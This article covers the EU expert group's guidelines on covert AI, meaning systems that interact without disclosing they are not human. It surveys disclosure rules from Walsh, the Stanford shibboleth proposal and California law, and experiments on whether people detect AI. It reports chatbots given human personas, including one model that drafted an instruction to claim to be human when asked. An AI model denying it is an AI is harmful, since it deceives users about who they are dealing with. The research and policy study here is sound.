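# Covert AI systems in the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

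## What the guidelines say about covert AI systems

A covert AI system is one that people interact with without being told, or being able to see, that it is not human. A chatbot that answers customers under a human name can be one, as can a synthetic telephone voice that the listener mistakes for a person's. The term comes from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which a group of experts wrote for the European Commission in 2018 and 2019. The guidelines include covert AI in a short list of "critical concerns", uses of AI that may conflict with the rights and principles they set out. They are not legally binding, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, imposes a related duty.

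The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), 52 people whom the European Commission appointed in June 2018, wrote the guidelines. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Its tasks were to write ethics guidelines for those who develop and deploy AI, and policy recommendations for the EU and its member states. In slides for a European Parliament panel, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), a member of the group, counted 23 experts from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. The group released a draft on 18 December 2018, and a public consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. The final text followed on 8 April 2019.

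### The draft and the final wording

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence devoted section 5.2 of its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) to covert AI. In the final guidelines, the passage is in Part C, section 2. It is one paragraph long in both versions, but the group changed it in several places.

| Point | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
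|---|---|---|
| The rule | A human "always has to know" whether the other party is a human being or a machine | People "should always know" whether they are "directly" interacting with one or the other |
| Who must see to it | "AI developers and deployers" | "AI practitioners" |
| Warning about power | Those who control AI could manipulate humans "on an unprecedented scale" | None |
| How to meet the rule | Make people aware, or make them "able to request and validate" the fact | The same two routes, with clear disclaimers as an example |
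| Border case | A human voice that an AI system filters | The same |
| Androids | They "can be considered covert AI systems" | No such sentence |
| Harms of confusion | Attachment, influence, a lower value placed on being human | The same |
| Ethical assessment | For humanoid and android robots | For human-like robots and, in a footnote, avatars |

A practitioner can weigh "should know" against cost or convenience, while the draft's "has to know" left no obvious room for that. The change didn't affect anyone's obligations, since nobody had to follow either version.

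The word "directly" probably matters more. The AI HLEG's draft had listed a right to know of "direct or indirect interaction with AI systems" under the principle of autonomy. The final passage on covert AI does not cover indirect interaction, such as when a program scores a bank customer's loan application before a human clerk writes the reply. It is harder to classify a call in which a call-centre worker reads out sentences composed by an AI system. The customer is talking to a human being, but the words come from a machine, and the group did not explain whether this counts as direct interaction.

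When the warning about manipulation was removed, the passage lost its only argument about power. The draft was more concerned that people in control of many such machines could steer others, at a scale no human sales force or propaganda office could match, than that a machine might fool someone. In the final version, the passage covers only the effects on an individual who mistakes a machine for a person. The final version's chapter on principles does state that AI systems should not, among other things, unjustifiably deceive or manipulate humans.

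The draft counted androids as covert AI systems because engineers build them to be as human-like as possible, and it added that their presence in society might change how people see humanity. Dropping this sentence made the concept clearer, because it had mixed a worry about what people know with one about what machines look like. An android is not covert if everyone knows it is an android. In the final text, whether a system is covert depends on what people know, and the worry about appearance is addressed separately by a call for careful ethical assessment of human-like robots. A footnote extends this call to avatars, which have no body but can show a convincing face on a screen.

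Both versions place responsibility on the makers and operators of AI systems, so people do not have to work out for themselves what they are talking to. The new term "AI practitioners" is, if anything, slightly broader than the old one, because the definition Smuha quotes from the final guidelines covers everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, except end-users and consumers. It therefore includes a company that only uses someone else's chatbot in its business.

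The group also kept the border case of a human voice altered by software, noting only that such cases "complicate the matter". Here a human chooses the words and an AI system produces the sound that the listener hears, so whether the listener is interacting with a human or a machine depends on whether one cares about the words or the sound.

The experts named the harms without much explanation. Attachment presumably means that people form bonds with something they believe is a person, and influence presumably means that they give its words as much weight as a person's. The lower value placed on being human is the most speculative harm, a slow cultural effect rather than an injury to anyone in particular. The only support the draft cited was a 2016 code of conduct for virtual reality by Michael Madary and Metzinger. That code is a work of ethics with recommendations for researchers and consumers,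 so the harms were informed conjecture at this stage.

### Knowing and being able to ask

Both versions have the same problem. The first sentence requires that people *always* know they are interacting with an AI system. The sentence on how to achieve this gives practitioners two options: they can make people aware of the fact, or make them "able to request and validate" it. Only the first option guarantees that people know, because someone who can ask but sees no reason to will not find out.

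The gap is widest for chatbots that imitate people well. Their users don't suspect a machine and so rarely ask, which means a right to ask protects them least. An operator could satisfy the second route with a system that almost nobody recognises as a machine, provided it answers honestly when someone does ask.

The word "validate" implies that people who ask whether they are dealing with an AI system need some way to check the answer, which would help if the operator lies. Neither version of the guidelines describes a way to do this. The final text gives clear and transparent disclaimers as an example, which suggests that people should be told without having to ask. But this is only an example, and the text still has "or" between telling people and letting them ask.

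### The firmer rule under "Communication"

The final guidelines also contain a stricter version of the same idea. One of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI in Chapter II is transparency, which the group divided into traceability, explainability and communication. Under communication, in section 1.4, the guidelines state that AI systems should not represent themselves as humans to users, that people have a right to be informed that they are interacting with an AI system, and that such systems must be identifiable as AI.

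This closes some of the gap. A system that gives itself a human biography breaks the rule even if no user has asked what it is. "Identifiable" is weaker than "identified", so one could still argue that a system complies if it reveals itself only on request, but the right to be informed makes that harder to argue. The rule's position in the document also matters, because practitioners are supposed to implement the seven requirements, while Part C consists of examples.

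The same section provides that people should have the option of refusing the AI system and dealing with a human being where compliance with fundamental rights requires it. The AI HLEG's December draft went somewhat further, listing "a right to opt out and a right of withdrawal" for consumers and users of AI without that condition. The final wording leaves practitioners to decide when fundamental rights are at stake, and a benefits office and a shop could reach different answers, perhaps rightly.

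Chapter III turns the requirements into self-assessment questions for practitioners. One is whether they have told users, by a disclaimer or some other means, that they are interacting with an AI system rather than another human being. Others, which relate to the harms in the covert AI passage, are whether the system encourages people to develop attachment and empathy towards it, and whether it clearly signals that its social interaction is simulated. According to the European Commission, the group published a revised checklist in July 2020 after a trial period with outside organisations.

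### The four companion concerns

The list covered four other subjects besides covert AI. The changes to those subjects went in different directions, so the edits to the covert AI passage were not necessarily part of a general weakening.

The first entry in the draft, "Identification without Consent", mainly concerned face recognition and other biometric methods. The group wrote that the default should be to assume people had not consented to automatic identification where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly warranted it. The final entry covers identifying and tracking people more generally. Consent is only one possible legal basis in this version, but practitioners who rely on it must find meaningful ways to obtain it. The AI Act later prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with listed exceptions.

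The final text is stricter than the draft in one respect on citizen scoring, meaning general ratings of people's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity". It covers large-scale scoring by private actors as well as public authorities. It also asks for ways to challenge and correct a score where people cannot opt out. The AI Act now bans social scoring by public and private bodies when it leads to certain kinds of unjustified or unrelated disadvantage.

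Lethal autonomous weapons are systems that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The group removed the draft's remark that these weapons could reduce collateral damage in armed conflict, for instance by sparing children. Both the draft and the final version support the European Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018, which called for a legally binding common position. The AI Act does not cover these weapons because it excludes systems for exclusively military purposes.

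The experts cut the entry on longer-term concerns more than any other. In December they had named artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision, explaining each in a footnote and acknowledging that such developments might be very unlikely. In April they kept a short paragraph calling for regular assessment of such risks and moved the examples into a footnote, noting that many consider them unrealistic. The AI Act later covered part of the subject in its duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its recitals mention problems of keeping models under control.

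### How the red lines became concerns

At first, some members of the group wanted prohibitions. Klöver and Fanta interviewed members for their report *No red lines*. According to the report, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two held several workshops and drew up a list containing research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

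An early leaked draft still contained a non-exhaustive list of AI applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to the law firm Freshfields, which took part in workshops the group held. In the draft of 18 December, the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI". Under it, the AI HLEG disclosed that the section had "sparked lively discussions" and that members had not agreed on how far the areas raised concerns. The group asked the public for input on this point.

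The heading changed before the consultation opened, so the 500 or so public comments cannot have caused that change. They could have affected only the second step, between December and April, when the group moved the list out of the chapter on ethical purpose. There, the list came right after the rights and principles and served as a catalogue of ways to violate them. In the final document, it comes at the end, after the assessment list, in a part that opens with examples of the opportunities AI offers for climate, health and education.

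According to Klöver and Fanta, Metzinger said that the many industry representatives pressed for the removal of the term "red lines" from the whole document, and that "non-negotiable" was removed with it. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, gave them a similar account. She attributed the removal in particular to the head of Digitaleurope, a technology trade association, who declined to comment. The journalists counted 26 of the 52 seats as industry's, including those held by trade associations, and four as held by experts in ethics.

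On 19 March 2019, three weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger told the Parliament panel that "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". His slides define "ethics-washing" as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In April, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. The excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* are harsher, describing the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and saying that convincing red lines would have to come from the next European Commission. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared the disappointment, having worked with Metzinger on passages that did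 not make it into the final version. Haggstrom also quotes a more favourable line from the op-ed, in which Metzinger calls the legal anchoring in European fundamental values "excellent".

Metzinger went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. In a passage of the final guidelines that Smuha quotes, the group describes certain fundamental rights, including human dignity, as absolute and not open to balancing. The group adds that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development and use of the AI system "should not proceed in that form". But the guidelines do not name any application to which this rule applies, so an operator of a covert chatbot could read all of them without learning that covert AI was once on a list of things not to do.

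Smuha describes calmer proceedings. The rules of procedure called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if consensus proved impossible, and Smuha concludes that no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but none did. Disagreements on the most controversial points often did not follow stakeholder lines.

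Smuha's examples for this last observation are artificial general intelligence, which members debated until the last hour of the last meeting, and the principle of beneficence. They do not include red lines. The journalists' own reporting supports Smuha on the longer-term risks. Klöver and Fanta write that the two members who threatened to leave over that section were the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, neither of them from industry. They also write that the section disappeared completely, though a short paragraph remained. And Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, worked for a company. The two accounts are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. Industry may well have led the resistance to red lines while the quarrel over artificial general intelligence split the academics.

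The signatures are weak evidence that members agreed with everything in the text. Metzinger signed it and attacked it in a national newspaper within days. Smuha notes that the consensus covered the document as a whole, and that its first page states that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. A consensus rule keeps any one camp from forcing a text on the rest, but it also lets a determined camp hold up a text it dislikes. A flat prohibition is easier to block in this way than an expression of concern.

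Smuha rejects the complaint that the guidelines were toothless, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups have no power to make law. Pachl considered voluntary rules "far too little". The disagreement was partly about timing, because the group still had its second task to do, and in its June 2019 recommendations it called on the EU to explore binding regulation for the critical concerns.

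## The main positions on whether people must be told

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones restaurants and hairdressers to book appointments in a synthetic voice. Duplex said "um" and "uh", which Google described as part of sounding natural and critics called human impersonation. The legal scholars Lamo and Calo noted in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that a receptionist who takes such a call is unlikely to know that the caller is a machine unless Google discloses it.

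American legislators were already worried about bots before Duplex, mainly because automated social media accounts had spread disinformation during the 2016 presidential election. Duplex raised a different problem because the booking was real and the receptionist lost nothing, so anyone who objected had to explain what was wrong with the call. The AI HLEG held that people should always know they are dealing with an AI. Others would require disclosure only on request, or only where concealment does harm, and some doubt that disclosure achieves much.

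### Telling people unprompted

Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, and his colleague Carissa Schoenick responded to Duplex by calling for "mandatory full disclosure". In *Google's lifelike new assistant opens up a creepy Pandora's box*, they argued that any AI should declare itself and that any AI-based content should be labelled. They wrote that people have a right to know whether they are sharing their thoughts, feelings and time with a person or a bot.

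One argument for such a right rests on autonomy, since people who don't know they are talking to a machine cannot decide whether they want to. The European Humanist Federation's *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* supported the draft's right to know on this ground, for both direct and indirect interaction. Paterson, Maker and colleagues (2022) argue from dignity in *The AI pretenders* that misleading people treats them as means to someone else's ends. They also see a risk of manipulation, because people who take a bot for a human may trust it too much and give away more information than they should. But they concede that too little is known about how humanlike bots affect trust.

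Only the first two arguments support a rule without exceptions. If manipulation were the only problem, it would be enough to require disclosure where manipulation is likely, and it is unlikely in a call to book a haircut.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed a law of this kind in 2016, two years before Duplex. He called it the "Turing Red Flag" law, after Alan Turing, who proposed a test of whether a machine can pass for a human, and an 1865 British act that required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Under Walsh's law, an autonomous system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. A bot negotiating the price of a car, for example, could then determine whether the dealer was human.

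Walsh also wanted designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else. A version of Duplex that introduced itself as a machine and then kept saying "um" like a person would meet the duty to identify itself, but perhaps not this design duty. For self-driving cars, Walsh suggested special number plates or a flashing magenta light. Walsh accepted that the law would have drawbacks, since machines that pass for people might improve interactive fiction and, more controversially, be better companions for the elderly.

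The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI, wanted the AI HLEG to drop the requirement. In its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, it argued that a right to know about AI presupposes that AI is inherently risky, and that such a rule will seem anachronistic in a decade or two, when AI is part of daily life.

Walsh had already partly conceded the point about time. Britain withdrew the red flag rule in 1896, and Walsh thought that society might likewise repeal an AI version once people were used to the machines. The point about risk is weaker, because a law can require a thing to be identifiable even if it isn't dangerous. Walsh's example is a Californian law that bans the public display of toy guns unless they are clear or brightly coloured. Toy guns are harmless, but police officers may mistake them for real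 ones.

Other organisations that commented on the draft were less hostile. The mobile operators' association GSMA (2019) generally supported the rule that people should always know, and asked only for companies to have flexibility in how they implement it. The Conference of European Churches (2019) called the challenge of covert systems significant but pointed out that some technologies have to be covert, especially in security and military use, such as a surveillance drone disguised as a "bird of prey". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights group, did not comment on the covert AI passage. These are only a handful of the comments the group received, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

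### Telling people who ask

Seven Stanford researchers proposed a lighter duty in Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021). An autonomous AI would have to identify itself whenever any agent, human or not, asked it to. It would answer with a "shibboleth", a cryptographic token that unambiguously marks it as artificial and contains a product identifier. If the system can learn from its surroundings, the token would also encode a fingerprint of who has owned it and how it was trained.

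The researchers imagine a call from an unpleasant debt collector who offers only bad repayment options. They suggest that the debtor might be less angry on learning for certain that the caller was a bot with a fixed menu. They think people reorient themselves well once they know what they are dealing with, so the law should guarantee that they can find out. They also argue that a ban on misleading bots cannot be enforced without a specific test. The token would provide that test and give some content to the word "validate" in the Ethics Guidelines.

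The rule, like the guidelines' option of letting people ask, does little for those who don't suspect they are dealing with an AI. The researchers themselves write that people are poor at spotting AI even when they are trying to, and that people who aren't looking for a bot may find it even harder. Asking is also awkward, since a human on the other end may take offence.

One reply is that people need not ask for the token themselves. Any agent may demand it, so a phone or browser could request it at the start of every conversation and display the result. This would come close to unprompted disclosure, at least for people with the right software. A harder problem is that although a valid token proves that the caller is a machine, a missing one does not prove that the caller is human, because a fraudster's bot would not supply it. The researchers also foresee human callers posing as bots to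 escape blame.

They leave open whether some systems should identify themselves without being asked, and whether hiding the truth could sometimes be ethical, for instance when an AI crisis counsellor is effective only if callers believe it is human.

### Telling people only where concealment does harm

California took a narrower approach in September 2018. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in effect since July 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity only if the bot's user intends to deceive them about the content of the communication. The deception must also be intended to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

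Under these conditions, a shop can give its chatbot a human name and let customers believe it is a person, as long as the shop doesn't intend to deceive them about the content of what the chatbot tells them. Duplex probably falls outside the law too, because it makes phone calls, while the law covers public-facing websites and applications, and because its bookings are genuine. Enforcement is also limited. People who are deceived can't sue under the law, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, although they may try to use the state's unfair competition law.

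The main argument for such narrow rules is based on free speech. A disclosure law makes the person behind a bot say something they might not choose to say. American courts accept this only if the rule fits closely with a significant public interest. Lamo and Calo think consumer protection could justify requiring disclosure from commercial bots, and that fair elections could justify requiring it from bots that campaign. They cannot think of an interest that would justify it for every bot in every setting. Some online art depends on the audience not knowing whether a person is behind an account, and a general rule would spoil it.

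They also worry that disclosure rules would threaten anonymity. Suppose an account keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician, who reports it as an undisclosed bot. A prosecutor can investigate only by finding out who runs the account. A human critic must come forward to prove they are human, and so loses the anonymity that the US Supreme Court has protected since 1960, when it struck down a ban on unsigned handbills. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* raises a similar concern, that careless labelling rules could lead platforms to take down lawful human speech.

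In 2019 Lamo and Calo wrote that people accused of being bots might show they were human by holding a conversation. Chatbots now converse too well for that to work, which has made the anonymity problem worse. But that problem mainly concerns social media accounts whose owners are unknown. When a bank or an airline runs a chatbot on its own website, the operator is already known, so a disclosure rule reveals nobody's identity.

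Supporters of a general right to know object that a harm-based rule does not help people like the receptionist. Lamo and Calo reply that legislators should regulate one context at a time, identifying the harm in each before they act. In its comment on the European draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2019) similarly wanted regulation to prevent harm in particular fields instead of targeting AI in general, though the comment did not mention covert AI.

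Harm-based rules also have a practical weakness, which Lamo and Calo themselves point out. Political bots do much of their damage collectively, by inflating a candidate's follower count or pushing a topic up the trending list, and labels on individual accounts may not undo that.

California has not broadened the law since. *California AB 410* (2025) would have extended the definition of a bot to applications as well as accounts, if a reasonable person could believe they were human, but a Senate committee shelved the bill in August 2025. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, recommends expanding the part of the law on commerce and adds that legislators would do better to move beyond transparency.

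### When telling people is not enough

In the early 2000s, a commercial chatbot called ELLEgirlBuddy posed as a teenager on instant-messaging services and steered girls towards a magazine's website. Lamo and Calo report that few of the girls took it for a real person, but many chatted with it at length, and the company studied the transcripts to learn about them as an advertising audience. A disclaimer would have told most of the girls nothing new.

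Paterson and colleagues doubt that disclaimers work even on people who don't know they are dealing with a machine. Most people will not read or understand them, as with privacy policies, and the wording may not suit older people or consumers with disabilities. A line of small print may also have no real effect if everything else about a bot is lifelike. They suggest that a clunkier interface might remind people more effectively, which is close to Walsh's demand about design.

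The worry has become more pressing with companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance to users who mostly know that they are talking to software. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The law does not explain how to apply this test. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to disclose in any case, given the risk of lawsuits. That risk is greater than under the 2018 law. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

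Users whom the operator knows to be minors get more protection. The operator must tell them that they are interacting with AI and, during continuous use, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required these reminders for all users. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis helplines. They must publish this procedure and tell the state each year how many referrals they made, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.

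The three-hour reminder is a repeated label. The suicide procedure is a different kind of rule because it protects users whatever they believe about the chatbot. California has since added more protections of this second kind. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online, including two that bar "addictive" social media for teenagers and limit their interactions with chatbots, according to CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

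The obvious objection to a deliberately clumsy interface is that it is paternalistic. An adult who knows that a companion is artificial and enjoys its company has made a choice, and the clumsy interface would make the product worse for everyone to protect some users. California has so far reserved its most intrusive rules for minors and users at risk of suicide, where few people would object to paternalism. It is harder to say what the state owes a lonely adult who has read the disclaimer and still talks to the companion all night.

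### Where the positions part

Part of the disagreement is moral, and no experiment will settle it. Students in an online class at Georgia Tech learned only after the final exam that a teaching assistant called Jill Watson was an AI. The system was meant to help them, and Etzioni and Schoenick do not report that any of them were harmed. If deception is wrong because it uses people, the university wronged the students, but under a harm-based rule it did nothing the law should address. Supporters of disclosure on demand would want to know whether any student had asked if Jill Watson was an AI and received a false answer.

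Other disagreements are about facts that experiments can test. Disclosure on demand depends on people suspecting that they are dealing with a machine, and the case for telling them unprompted is stronger if they can't detect it unaided. Both forms of disclosure also assume that knowing makes a difference. The Stanford researchers expect people to adjust once they learn the truth, whereas Paterson and colleagues doubt that a notice changes much when the rest of the design contradicts it.

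The positions also differ on who bears the duty. Walsh's rule about design would fall on the people who build AI systems. The shibboleth would too in practice, since someone has to build the token in. The 2018 Californian law makes whoever uses the bot liable and imposes no duty on online platforms. The Center for Data Innovation also prefers to hold operators responsible for how they use AI. Operator responsibility suits a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know that a customer has given it a human name. But it leaves a small shop answerable for a chatbot that it bought and may not be able to alter.

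### A human agent with AI-drafted replies

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's help desk. A language model drafts each reply, and an employee reads the draft, perhaps changes a word, and sends it under their own name.

Etzioni and Schoenick would presumably want a label on computer-generated text, because they ask for one on all AI-based content. Walsh was less sure. A program that writes text is typically not autonomous, so a narrow reading of the red flag law would leave it out. Walsh would still personally prefer to know, because knowing would affect how emotionally engaged a reader becomes.

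The shibboleth rule has the same difficulty, because it covers only agents that function autonomously. Stanford HAI's hard boundary cases include a nearly identical situation, in which customer service staff give terse suggestions and a model turns them into seamless prose. A customer who asks "Am I talking to a bot?" will truthfully be told "no", but that answer is misleading if they wanted to know whether anyone had meant the apology.

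The bank almost certainly does not violate California's 2018 law. The law defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not result from a person, and here a person sends every message. This is less clear if the employee approves hundreds of drafts an hour without reading them, but even then the bank would violate the law only if it intended to deceive people about a sale or a vote. Lamo and Calo noted in 2019 that it would be especially difficult to draft rules for hybrids of human and bot.

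Those who think disclosure is not enough would expect little from a line saying that AI helped write the message. Such a line could soon appear under most business correspondence, and customers would stop noticing it. These critics would instead examine the drafts themselves, for example whether the model expresses sympathy to keep a customer from closing an account.

Whether the employee exercises any judgement over what goes out seems to matter most. If they do, the customer is dealing with a person who has a good writing tool; otherwise, they are dealing with a machine whose messages are signed with an employee's name. The two can look identical to the customer, so a rule based on the difference would have to place the duty on the bank, which sets the pace of the work and can find out whether its staff read what they send.

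## What experiments show about hidden and disclosed AI

A right to ask whether one is dealing with an AI is more useful the more often people suspect that they are. How often they suspect it depends on whether the system writes, speaks or appears on video, and on how hard its operator tries to hide that it is an AI.

### Can people tell?

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; results first released in 2025) reports the most thorough text-based test. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to pick the person. Interrogators who can't tell the two apart will pick the AI about half the time. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 paid volunteers recruited through the website Prolific. They played 1,023 games.

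Some models got only background, such as recent news, and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the AI for the human.

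| AI system | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, participants judged it to be human more often than they did the actual humans. Without the persona, the students usually identified the same model as an AI, although the Prolific participants did not do significantly better than chance. Alert users will therefore often recognise a chatbot unless its operator disguises it, which can be done by adding some instructions.

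Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and games fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona to its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 passed for the human in 59% of games and ELIZA in 17%.

Unlike a bank's customer, these interrogators knew that one of the two was a machine and had a real person to compare it with. But they had no special incentive to get it right and no feedback to learn from. Those who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others. Typing nonsense or telling the model to ignore its instructions worked best, but few people would try either on a help desk.

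The result also holds outside American English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish. They predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail it because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, the test could have missed a modest ability to detect the model. The judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2 of them.

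Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model and asked it to draft its own persona instructions. The draft included an instruction to say it was human if anyone asked. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games asked that question directly in 19% of cases, but asking is useless when the model has such an instruction.

Friends may not be much better than strangers at telling a person from an AI imitation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates one of them, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with both and picked the real person 13 times, which is not distinguishable from guessing. The system imitated only one person, the sample was very small, and the rules discouraged questions that only that person could answer.

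*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a partial exception, reports that AI agents remained detectable in group chats, where they wrote messages more than three times as long as people's. But half of the participants whom people labelled human were AI agents.

Speech has been harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played recorded conversations to 397 listeners and collected 2,968 judgments. Listeners took the nine speech systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real English speakers and 70% for real Chinese speakers. The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely said "um" or breathed audibly. The recordings date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may do better.

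Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, got the opposite result with the opening seconds of scam calls. Their 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of 16 clips correctly, which is worse than chance. But the human speakers were reading a script with the hesitations written in, and most listeners mistook five of the eight human clips for AI, so the study may have measured how artificial people sound when they read aloud. Training might not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not improve their judgments.

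Only one of these studies kept people unaware that a machine might be involved, and it used video. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 people on live calls with AI agents instructed to pose as human. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and 1% said they never had. Participants mentioned odd movements, voices and facial expressions. The agents also took nearly four seconds on average to reply, whereas people typically take about a quarter of a second. The figures probably overstate how well participants detected the AI, because the question asked how long they had taken to realise they were talking to one, which told them that they had been.

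For now, covert AI is therefore mainly a problem in text and in short or recorded speech. A law that relies on people asking whether they are talking to an AI would work acceptably for a video agent whose face moves stiffly, but badly for a chatbot with a persona.

### Does hiding the AI change what people do?

The best-known field experiment predates chatbots that run on large language models. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The caller followed a tight script. Customers who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to proficient salespeople, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, the purchase rate fell by 79.7%.

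*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (INFORMS, 2019) describes an experiment with customers of a financial services company, some of whom were told about the bot only after the conversation or after the purchase. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure reduced sales, but less so if customers had used AI before or were told late. A notice after the purchase protects sales because it comes too late to affect the decision.

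The experiment can't show how people would react to a good modern assistant. It also can't fully separate dislike of AI from dislike of automated sales calls, since a call that opens by saying the caller is a machine sounds like the sales calls people have learned to hang up on.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment without conversation. In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Half played with a person and half with a learning algorithm. Within each half, some players were told the truth about their partner and others were told a lie, so the researchers could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the player's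 beliefs about the partner.

People cooperated with the algorithm 46% of the time and with other people 41%, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the rounds. But players who believed that their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which eliminated the algorithm's advantage. This gap was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second, and good behaviour by the bot did not close it. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made practically no difference.

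A game with a few buttons shows that people's beliefs about their partner can change their behaviour even when the partner acts the same way. However, such a game is very different from a phone call or a friendship.

A more recent field experiment found a smaller effect in the same direction. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomised calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the dispatcher was a chatbot cut the drivers' response rate by about 11%, while making the chatbot sound more human raised it. Drivers may care less than sales prospects about who is calling, since a load pays the same whoever offers it.

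In advertising, the effect can reverse. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, which combines a field experiment on social media with a survey experiment, reports that consumers responded better when they learned that ChatGPT had helped with the text. People generally don't expect a personal exchange when they read an advert, so disclosure perhaps gave them less reason to be disappointed.

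### A cost, or a sign that the secret mattered

A company can see the fall in sales as what it loses by being honest. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take this view seriously and ask whether people might accept hidden bots in return for better cooperation. They recognise that a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would therefore have to agree in advance on a general policy, much as orchestras agreed to audition musicians behind a screen. The researchers insist that the choice belongs to the people who deal with the machines.

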